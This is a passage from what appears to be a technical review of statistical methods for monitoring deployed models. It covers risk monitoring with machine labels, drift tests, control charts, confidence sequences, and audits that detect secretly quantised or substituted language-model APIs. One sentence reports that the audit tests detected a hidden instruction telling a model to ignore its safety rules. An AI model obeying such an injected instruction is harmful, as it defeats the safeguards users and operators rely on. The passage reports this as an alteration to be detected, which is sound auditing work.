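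A team that can get even a few true labels needs much weaker assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a second model label every case and use the few true labels to correct its mistakes.

Suppose a company has 1,500 unlabelled cases and 100 with true labels. Measured against the labelling model's labels, the deployed model is wrong on about 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the 100 labelled cases, its error rate is 14% using the labelling model's labels and 20% using the true labels. The labelling model underestimated the error rate on those cases by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 6%, or 18%.

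In general, let f be the deployed model and ℓ the loss. With N unlabelled cases x̃ and n labelled cases x, and writing ỹ for a label from the labelling model, the estimated risk is

R = (η/N) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)]

The weight given to the machine labels, η, is 1 in the example. The two terms that contain η cancel on average, because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Bad machine labels can therefore make the estimate noisier, but they don't bias it.

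The value of η that gives the least noise is

η = Cov(true loss, synthetic loss) / [(1 + n/N) Var(synthetic loss)]

where the synthetic loss is the loss according to the machine label. If the two losses are unrelated, η is zero and the method uses only the true labels. Suppose there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, both losses average 20%, and their correlation is 0.7. The best η is then about 0.66, and the variance of the estimate is 46% lower than with true labels alone. The team doesn't know these quantities in advance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate η from recent data, always leaving out the current batch so that the estimate stays unbiased.

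The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average risk since deployment and an upper bound on the reference risk. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 25% in most of their experiments. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the machine labels.

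The image experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures with slowly increasing random noise. Each step brought one picture with a true label and 15 without, and a larger network supplied the machine labels. The true risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor, which used both kinds of label, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor with no true labels never did.

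A team can also use the deployed model as its own labelling model. Counting errors would then be useless, because the labels would always match the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss, which compares the model's class probabilities with the label and so reflects its confidence. The alarm again came at about step 760, compared with step 790 using true labels alone.

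They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from several collections, including medical exams and tests of everyday reasoning. From step 200, they introduced questions that another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered wrongly. The true risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. With true labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With machine labels too, the time of the alarm depended on the labelling model:

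| Labelling model | Alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Alarm step, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the delay between the risk passing the limit and the alarm fell from about 250 steps to 170. With the weakest labelling model and a fixed η, machine labels saved almost no time. In runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below its target of 15%.

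The gains are modest, partly because the corrected estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the bounds. Monitoring the average risk since deployment also delays alarms in every version of the method, because good early results offset later errors for a while. Even so, saving 30 to 80 true labels per alarm could matter to a team that pays experts for them.

The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases. A company can do this for question answering by having a person mark one answer in 16. A lender can't do this because it waits two years for each label and never sees outcomes for the applicants it rejects.

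### Evidence from hospitals

Researchers can use hospital records to check a drift alarm against what later happened to the patients. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether a general internal medicine patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance fell little or not at all, so any alarm would have been unnecessary. D3M raised few alarms and had a lower false positive rate than the methods they compared it with.

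The researchers then trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that range. Performance clearly fell, and all the methods detected the shift, including the ordinary drift tests. In these two cases, ordinary tests detected the harmful shift but also raised alarms when there was no harm. Two cases can't show how often drift alarms and falls in accuracy coincide in hospitals generally, and the researchers created the age shift themselves.

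Other clinical studies show that a model can get worse on one measure while holding steady on another. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their calibration got worse as the injury's frequency and its relationship with the predictors changed. This might matter little to a hospital that uses such a model only to decide whom to see first, but a hospital that treats everyone above a 20% predicted risk could treat too many or too few patients.

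The kidney study also gives reason to be cautious about confidence-based estimates, because they depend on calibration. Guan and colleagues report the same problem in models that predict death within 30 days of admission.

Models can also stay useful for some time without retraining. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths in hospital could remain effective for more than a year before they gradually declined and needed retraining. But a study of heart surgery in the UK from 2012 to 2019 found strong evidence that its models got worse over time.

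Researchers gave GPT-4 the questions from a radiology exam and asked it the same questions again several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The researchers needed the answer key to tell how many answers had gone from right to wrong.

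## Running drift tests continuously

Most of the error rates so far are for a single comparison between two samples. A team monitoring a deployed model repeats the comparison every day or hour, often separately for each input, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a team tests 14 features for drift every day at the 5% level, and nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Over 30 days the team runs 420 tests and should expect 0.05 × 420 = 21 false alarms.

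Real features are usually correlated, as income and loan size are, so their false rejections tend to fall on the same days. Fewer days then have an alarm, but the average number of rejections is still 21.

Daily tests that share a reference sample are also correlated. If the reference happens to contain too few young applicants, every later batch will look too young, which can cause false alarms for months. A much larger reference sample makes this less likely.

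With the Bonferroni correction, the team runs each of the 14 daily tests at a significance level of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the chance of a false alarm on any one day at or below 5%, whether or not the features are correlated. Over 30 days, though, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 78% if the tests are independent. To keep it at or below 5% for the whole month, the team must divide 0.05 by 420, the number of tests it runs in that time.

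The price is power. The invented lender, with 400 applicants in each batch, had a 69% chance of noticing when the share with irregular incomes rose from 20% to 25%. A stricter level makes that much less likely:

| Tests covered by the correction | Significance level for each test | Chance of detecting the change in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 69% |
| 14 | 0.0036 | 35% |
| 420 | 0.00012 | 11% |

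Bonferroni also requires the team to know in advance how many tests it will run, and a monitor usually has no planned end date.

### Checking the same test as data arrive

Some teams pool all the data since deployment and rerun the test whenever more arrive. This breaks the test's guarantee too, because the 5% false alarm rate holds only if the team chooses the sample size before seeing the data. If the team checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false alarm rate is about 19%. With 50 batches it is about 32%, and with no limit on the number of batches it approaches 100%.

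Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an analyst can't keep recalculating an ordinary interval and use the data to decide when to draw a conclusion. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

A Bonferroni correction would control the false alarm rate, but it becomes far too strict because it doesn't account for the overlap between these tests. The overlap is heavy because each test reuses all the earlier data. Two other tools handle repeated checks better.

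### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a production process changes. The chart plots one quantity per batch, with limits usually set three standard errors above and below its normal average. For the lender's 400 weekly applicants, the limits are 14% and 26%. If nothing has changed, the share falls outside them in about 0.27% of weeks, or once in 370 weeks on average. This average time to a false alarm is called the average run length.

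A basic chart is slow to detect small changes because it tests each batch separately. If the share rises to 25%, the lender will typically wait about three weeks for an alarm, but the average wait is about 37 weeks if the share rises to only 22%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. Let z be this week's deviation from normal, in standard errors. The running sum is

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

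and the chart raises an alarm when S passes 5. Suppose the share is 23% every week, which is 1.5 standard errors above normal. The sum then grows by 1 a week and passes 5 in the sixth week, although no single week would have set off even an ordinary 5% test. With a second sum for decreases, false alarms come about every 465 weeks on average, and a rise to 22% takes about ten weeks to detect.

A team can chart PSI or an MMD estimate the same way if it has enough ordinary batches to learn the usual average and spread. But the three-standard-error rule assumes a roughly normal distribution, and PSI is skewed. Under its chi-square approximation, PSI with ten bins passes the upper limit by chance about once every hundred checks, causing a false alarm. Setting the limit directly from the values in ordinary batches would be better.

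Some authors use control-chart terms more loosely. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as classical statistical process control, but the method is a t-test on a single window of data. It divides the training, reference and current samples into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to one reference batch and to one current batch, then tests whether the two distances differ on average.

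Their method reduces the computation needed for frequent testing. With 5,000 records in each sample, split into 50 batches of 100, it needs roughly a 2,500th of the computation of an MMD test that runs 100 permutations on the full samples. A team that runs it every day still has to account for the repeated testing.

### Confidence sequences

Any control chart will raise a false alarm eventually. A confidence sequence can instead limit the chance of ever raising one. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, and so on, such that

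P(Cₜ contains the true value for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), this is equivalent to requiring that the interval be reliable whenever the analyst chooses to stop. A team can therefore check the interval after every case and act on the result.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is through betting. For each candidate value of the error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and makes bets that are fair if that value is correct. In that case, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the analyst rules out that value. The remaining values form the interval.

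To test a candidate error rate of 10%, the gambler places a bet that doubles their money each time the model is wrong and shrinks it by a ninth each time the model is right. The bet is fair at that rate because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the model makes 14 errors in its first 70 cases, the gambler has 2¹⁴ × (8/9)⁵⁶, or about 22 dollars, which rules out 10%. Lower rates are also ruled out, since the gambler would lose money on average at those rates, so the team can conclude that the error rate is above 10%.

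With an ordinary one-sided test on 70 cases, the team could reach the same conclusion from only 12 errors, but it must have chosen the number of cases beforehand. A test that lets the team look at any time requires two more errors.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals because they must hold at every sample size at once. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes versions that an analyst can tune for a planned sample size and still use if testing continues past it. Exact guarantees also require strong assumptions, such as known limits on the data. The 2021 paper on asymptotic confidence sequences relaxes these assumptions, but its guarantee is only approximate.

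### An alarm for rising risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply confidence sequences to a model's risk, so that harmless drift does not cause an alarm. Their monitor needs true labels for at least some current cases, although the labels can arrive late or in batches. The alarm rule is the one that Zhang and colleagues later extended to machine labels. Let U be the upper bound on the risk on reference data (the source risk), Lₜ the lower bound on the current risk, which a confidence sequence updates as labels arrive, and ε the tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm if

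Lₜ > U + ε

This rule limits false alarms. Suppose both bounds are correct and the true increase in risk is within the tolerance ε. Then Lₜ is at most the current risk, which is at most the source risk plus ε, which is at most U + ε, so the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm can therefore happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

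The number of reference labels affects how large an increase the monitor can detect. One standard formula for the upper bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

U = measured risk + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of reference cases and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose the model's measured error rate is 10%, and the team allows δ = 2.5% and a tolerance of five percentage points. With 1,000 reference labels, U is 14.3%, so the lower bound on current risk must pass 19.3% to raise an alarm. With 10,000 labels, it only has to pass 16.4%.

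Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds when losses vary little, and Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance. In the version that Zhang and colleagues build on, the lower bound depends on how much each new batch's loss differs from the average of the earlier batches, so steady losses give a tighter bound. The loss must also have a fixed range, so an error rate works but logarithmic loss, which can be infinite, does not.

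The monitor allows the distribution to keep changing, but in that case it tracks the average risk since deployment. If a model has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test fires. Tests that start around the time of a late change leave out the long run of good results before it.

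However, running so many tests makes false alarms accumulate again. The guarantee becomes an average run length, the mean number of steps before a false alarm, of at least 1/δ, where δ is now each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm. At δ = 5% this guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so a team that wants 1,000 needs δ = 0.1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detection method to the same problem and detects larger rises in risk with a shorter expected delay.

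A team without any current labels can't use this rule directly, and label-free versions need extra assumptions about the model's errors.

### False alarms in a month of daily tests

Singh also counted false alarms in the 2026 simulation on the Adult Income data, where MMD with default settings missed the injected changes in age. Singh drew a new batch from the reference data each day for 30 days, so every alarm was false, and repeated the 30-day run with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

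| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | KS | Classifier of old and new data | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Sampling theory predicts the PSI result for batches of 50 records. One feature with ten equal bins passes 0.2 in about 35% of batches, so at least one of 14 independent features would do so almost every day. With 100 records, the same calculation predicts alarms on about seven days, but Singh found them on 29. Rare categories may explain the difference. A batch of 100 people can easily contain nobody from a small category, and the result then depends on how the software handles the zero. Singh recommends PSI only for batches of more than about 200 records, but that figure probably depends on the dataset.

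PSI was somewhat better than KS at detecting the smallest change. With 200 records a day and ages rising by five years, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the days with drift and KS on 30%. For a 20-year rise, KS raised an alarm on 90% of those days and PSI on 84%.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms and makes the tests less sensitive. The paper's tables support neither claim. KS, MMD and LSDD (another kernel method) have the same false alarm counts with and without the correction at all ten batch sizes, and the paper reports no detection rates with the correction. It also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as about 0.007, which is 0.05/7, when it should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036.

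The correction makes little sense for MMD, because MMD compares whole records in a single test. Singh used 100 permutations, so the smallest possible p-value under the standard formula is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A correctly calculated p-value could never have fallen below either corrected threshold, yet the table reports some MMD alarms with the correction.

The KS counts are also odd, because fourteen uncorrected tests should produce a false alarm on about half the days if the features are independent, but Singh reports false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction. This is a small study by one author, with one dataset and drift in one variable. It is good evidence that a PSI threshold of 0.2 can be useless with small daily batches, but it doesn't reliably rank the other tests.

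### Fixed and rolling references

The choice between a fixed and a rolling reference also affects how often a monitor raises an alarm. In the earlier example of slow drift, the share of applicants with irregular incomes rises from 20% by one percentage point a month. If the lender has 1,600 applicants a month, a test at the 5% level with a rolling reference has about an 11% chance of raising an alarm each month, compared with 5% if there were no drift. A test against a large fixed reference has an 84% chance of detecting the change by the third month and is nearly certain to detect it by the sixth.

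With the fixed reference, the monitor keeps raising alarms about a permanent change even after the team has investigated it. If the lender starts advertising to freelancers and decides that its model still works, the alarms will continue until someone updates the reference, and they could hide a new problem. A rolling reference would raise an alarm when the campaign starts and then adapt.

It adapts to faults just as easily. If a software error starts recording every income as zero, the faulty data become the reference in the next period and the alarm stops. It may sound again when someone fixes the error.

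Seasonal changes can set off both kinds of monitor. A shop that compares December's data with a reference from June will probably find drift every year, and so will one that compares it with November's. Comparing it with the previous December's data removes the usual seasonal pattern but leaves a year of other changes. A team can also run two monitors, one with a rolling reference to catch sudden faults and one with a fixed reference to catch slow drift, as long as it counts both when it calculates its false alarm rate.

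If a prediction monitor keeps its old reference after the model is retrained, it will compare the new model's outputs with the old model's, so an alarm may show only that the model has changed.

### What teams do in practice

Naveed and colleagues found that teams commonly detect problems by checking a metric against a threshold. Teams tend to monitor traditional models on a schedule or in real time, and generative models more often in real time. Software does most of the detection and alerting, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alarms. Sources most often reported difficulty tracing a problem to the part of the system that caused it (31 cases). Fifteen reported trouble with thresholds and the quality of alerts, including alert fatigue, in which engineers stop paying attention to alarms because there are too many.

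Nigenda and colleagues' description of Amazon's monitoring service is more detailed, although it dates from 2022. The service logs a model's inputs and outputs, or only a sample of them if the customer prefers. It analyses the data in hourly batches, after a random delay of up to 20 minutes so that the jobs don't all start at once. If true labels arrive later, the customer uploads them with an identifier for each request, and the service matches them to the predictions.

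Its standard drift tests are variants of the t-test, which compares averages, and the KS test. Both variants check whether two distributions differ by more than a chosen tolerance. This is a sensible default for an hourly monitor, because a plain 5% test would run 720 times in 30 days and produce about 36 false alarms even for a single feature.

Nigenda and colleagues define the distance in the service's KS test as the largest gap between matching histogram bars, whereas the usual test uses the largest gap between cumulative curves. Suppose each of ten income bins holds 10% of applicants, and then the lower five each lose four percentage points while the upper five each gain four. The largest gap between bars is four points, but the largest gap between cumulative curves is 20. With a tolerance of 0.1, or 10 points, the usual test would flag this change and the service's version would not.

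Defaults like these matter because only about one in three customers brought their own analysis software. Another default, for alarms about bias against groups of people, looks doubtful. The service estimates the uncertainty of a bias measure by resampling the data, and Nigenda and colleagues set the number of resamples to five. They say the number made little difference to accuracy, but in their test, five was the only setting that stayed unreliable on larger samples when there was no bias.

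The service sends its results to Amazon CloudWatch, where customers can set alarms to alert the model's operators. The right response is often to repair the data. In one example, an operator investigates an alert about the number of columns and discovers that another system has changed how it encodes a feature. Reversing that change may be the quickest fix. In another example, a bank made age an optional field on its loan applications, and the monitor alerted the model's maintainers.

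An alert can also start retraining automatically. To test whether this is better than retraining on a schedule, Nigenda and colleagues simulated a simple linear relationship that changed after every 100 cases. One system retrained at regular intervals, and the other retrained when its error over the last 100 cases passed a threshold. For the same number of retrainings, the second had lower error. But it measured its error against the true answers, and each retraining restored a perfect match with the current relationship. The experiment therefore supports retraining when labels show that a model has got worse, but it did not test retraining in response to drift in unlabelled data.

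## Two-sample tests on language model outputs

A classifier's predictions fall into a fixed set of classes, so a team can count the predictions in each class and test those counts. A language model instead writes text by choosing one token after another, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so it could in principle produce about 10²⁵⁵ different sequences of 50 tokens. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any sample, so two samples of a few hundred replies may have none in common.

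The same prompt can also get a different reply each time, because the model gives every token a probability and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Replies depend on the prompts too. If a shop's customers stop asking about deliveries and start asking about refunds, its chatbot will write different replies even if the model hasn't changed. A team can avoid this by sending a fixed set of prompts to the reference model and the current one. Any drift in the replies must then come from the model or the software that runs it, but the team learns nothing about prompts outside the set.

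### Representing text

The easiest way to reuse the earlier tests is to turn each reply into an embedding, then run MMD or a classifier on the embeddings. This should work for a change of topic or language, but it can miss subtler changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four language models from their quantised versions, which store the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. They used 10,000 replies from each version and four text encoders. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. The same set-up had reached about 98% in earlier work that compared entirely different models.

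A string kernel instead measures the similarity of two texts directly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared three:

- The one-hot kernel is 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The all-substrings kernel counts the sequences of tokens that both replies contain, of every length.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same token.

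If each word is a token, then for "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is a city" the one-hot kernel gives 0, the all-substrings kernel gives 3 ("Paris", "is" and "Paris is") and the Hamming kernel gives 2. The one-hot kernel is of little use in a small sample where no reply occurs twice. The Hamming kernel is fast, but it can miss shared text when one reply has an extra word at the start. For example, "Yes Paris is the" and "Paris is the capital" share three words in the same order but have no matching positions.

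The team can reduce a reply to one number, the average log-probability of its tokens. It runs the reply through a reference model, records the probability that the model gives to each token, and averages the logarithms. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has an average of −0.77. A KS test can then compare two samples of these averages, but very different replies can have the same average. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average matched that of the original, and detectors based on the average then did little better than chance.

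### Model equality testing

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through an API. Customers send prompts to the API and it returns text. They can't see whether the provider has quantised the model or changed it in some other way. Gao and colleagues' test looks for such changes using only the text:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and use the same temperature and maximum length throughout.
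2. Collect replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the API.
3. Estimate MMD with the Hamming kernel, giving a similarity of zero to any two replies that answer different prompts.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two samples many times to find how large the estimate gets by chance.

A customer can also check whether an API has changed over time by using its outputs from an earlier date as the reference sample.

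Suppose that for one prompt the trusted copy writes "the red car" and "the red bus", and the API writes "the blue car" and "a blue bus". The two trusted replies match in two positions, and the two API replies match in one. The four pairs of one trusted reply and one API reply match in 2, 0, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1. The MMD estimate is therefore 2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1.

The Hamming kernel only detects changes in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model writes "yes sir" half the time and "no madam" the other half, while another writes "yes madam" and "no sir" equally often. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the true MMD between them is zero. The all-substrings kernel would detect this difference, but it is slow and had less power in small samples.

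Gao and colleagues measured the test's power on open-weight models that they had altered. They asked each model to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, in five languages, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They set the threshold by drawing both samples from the trusted copy 1,000 times, and found the same trends when they shuffled the replies instead. Median power across the alterations was 77.4% at the 5% level. The table shows how much power varied between models. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text.

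| Model | Quantised to 4 bits | Quantised to 8 bits | Watermarked | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The false alarm rates in the last column are close to 5%, as they should be. Power depends heavily on the model, and a result for Llama 3 may not hold even for Llama 3.1.

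The test also detected further training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. The test's power was above 50% after a single pass through the examples, which took 42 training steps at a low learning rate. Training on one kind of text therefore changed the model's replies to a quite different kind of prompt. This matters for a self-training loop because every round trains the model.

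### The audit of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a version of Llama 3 or 3.1 from one of nine providers. They used Wikipedia prompts for all of them, and added coding tasks and general instructions for the smaller models. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its replies differed from those of trusted copies of the model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The difference had to be significant at the 1% level in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint.

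Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large. The estimated MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the trusted copy was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

An endpoint can pass without being identical to the trusted copy. Together.ai passed every test, although it had said publicly that it used quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The audit also had less power than the simulations, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from both copies, and because APIs return text rather than tokens, so the test had to compare characters, which makes the sequences much longer.

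### Ranking each reply against a reference model

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use log-probabilities without comparing replies to different prompts. Their test, RUT, takes probabilities from the team's own copy of the model and needs only plain text from the API. The team sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to its own copy, then scores every reply.

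The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of a reply's tokens. At each position, the reference model ranks the possible next tokens by probability, with the most probable at rank 1. For a reply whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 4, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.39)/3, or 0.46. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores and found that this one separated models best.

The test then places the API's reply among the m replies from the reference model:

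r = (number of reference replies with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 of the 100 reference replies have a lower score and none has the same score, r is 0.70. If the model hasn't changed, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the provider secretly lowered the temperature, the model would choose the most probable tokens more often, and too many values of r would be low.

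The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the spread is even. With n prompts and the values of r sorted from smallest to largest, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

For four prompts, values spread perfectly evenly between 0 and 1 would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an ω² of 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with the Hamming MMD test and with a KS test on the same scores, with 100 API calls per test. A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model, so they varied the share of substituted requests from zero to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that couldn't detect substitution would average 0.05, its false alarm rate.

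| Substitute model | RUT | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 | below 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 | below 0.01 |

RUT and the KS test use the same scores, so the gap between their results shows how much it helps to compare replies within each prompt. The KS test is too strict because it pools scores from easy and hard prompts and allows for chance differences in the mix of prompts, even though both samples contain the same prompts.

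RUT's advantage over MMD is less clear. The comparison gave both tests the same number of API calls, but RUT also used 10,000 replies from the reference model. This setup is reasonable for a customer who pays per call and can run the reference model cheaply on local hardware. RUT also covered ten times as many prompts, because Zhu and colleagues ran MMD on ten prompts with ten replies each.

All three tests were much better at detecting a hidden instruction that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Average power was above 0.75 in every case.

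### Small changes and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues ran the Hamming MMD test on models quantised to 8 bits. For smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, even when every reply came from the quantised version. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but not with the power of 0.79 they found for Llama 3 8B.

For larger models, the test worked until Cai and colleagues mixed replies from the two versions. When only 20% of replies came from the quantised model, power fell to about 5%. This happened because MMD measures a squared distance, so if a share q of the replies come from the changed model, the true MMD is q² times what it would be if they all did. At 20%, it is 4% of that value.

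This weakness matters even when no one is trying to cheat, because a fault on one server in five would dilute the evidence just as much. An operator can avoid the problem by testing each server separately, but an outside customer usually can't.

### The same model on different software

A test can also raise a false alarm when nobody has changed the model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with greedy decoding, which should make the replies deterministic. The replies from API services never exactly matched those from the team's own copies.

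Rounding is one reason the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up millions of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different token.

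The order of the sums can also change from minute to minute on the same machine, because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch and the order depends on the batch's size. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who say replies are not reproducible mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. In one of the lab's experiments, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies. The lab wrote software that gives the same result for any batch size, but replies can still differ between types of chip or between programs.

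These differences make exact matching useless as a test. They are less of a problem for a two-sample test if they affect both samples equally, because shuffling the replies accounts for them. But a reference sample from a quiet test server and a current sample from a busy production server may differ slightly even if the model is the same, and the test will detect this difference if the samples are large enough. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte describe a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has just generated. If generation and training round numbers differently, the model that generates the text differs slightly from the one being trained on it, which can make training unstable.

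Zhu and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect on a test can be. They ran the same three models on two types of Nvidia chip and tested for a difference between the outputs at the 5% level. MMD detected a difference in 14%, 14% and 8% of trials, and RUT did so in 9%, 6% and 6%.

Formatting can cause much larger false differences. One service left out the space at the start of each reply from Mistral 7B, which shifted every character by one position. The Hamming MMD test then reported a difference in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it reported one in 21% of trials, close to RUT's 19%.

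Cai and colleagues also state that MMD between copies of the same model can be quite large, even at a reputable provider such as Together. They cite Gao and colleagues for this, but Together passed every test in Gao and colleagues' audit. Karvonen and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured differences between honest set-ups token by token.

Token-DiFR removes most of the randomness by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. The checker runs the provider's reply through a trusted copy of the model and finds which token that copy would have drawn at each position. More than 98% of tokens typically match. Where they don't, the method records how far the trusted copy's choice outscored the provider's. It detected a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect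 subtler changes.

For two of the three models, honest set-ups hardly differed. For the third, Qwen3-30B, running the unaltered model on Hugging Face's program instead of the original one produced an average gap of 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for a version quantised to 4 bits and run on the original program. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison for this model, and say that users must decide which differences between programs they will accept.

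A team can make that decision in advance by collecting replies from every set-up it considers acceptable and setting the threshold above the differences among them. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest making a small change, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and treating any difference smaller than the one it produces as harmless. Both approaches serve the same purpose as a tolerance for PSI.

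### Different or worse

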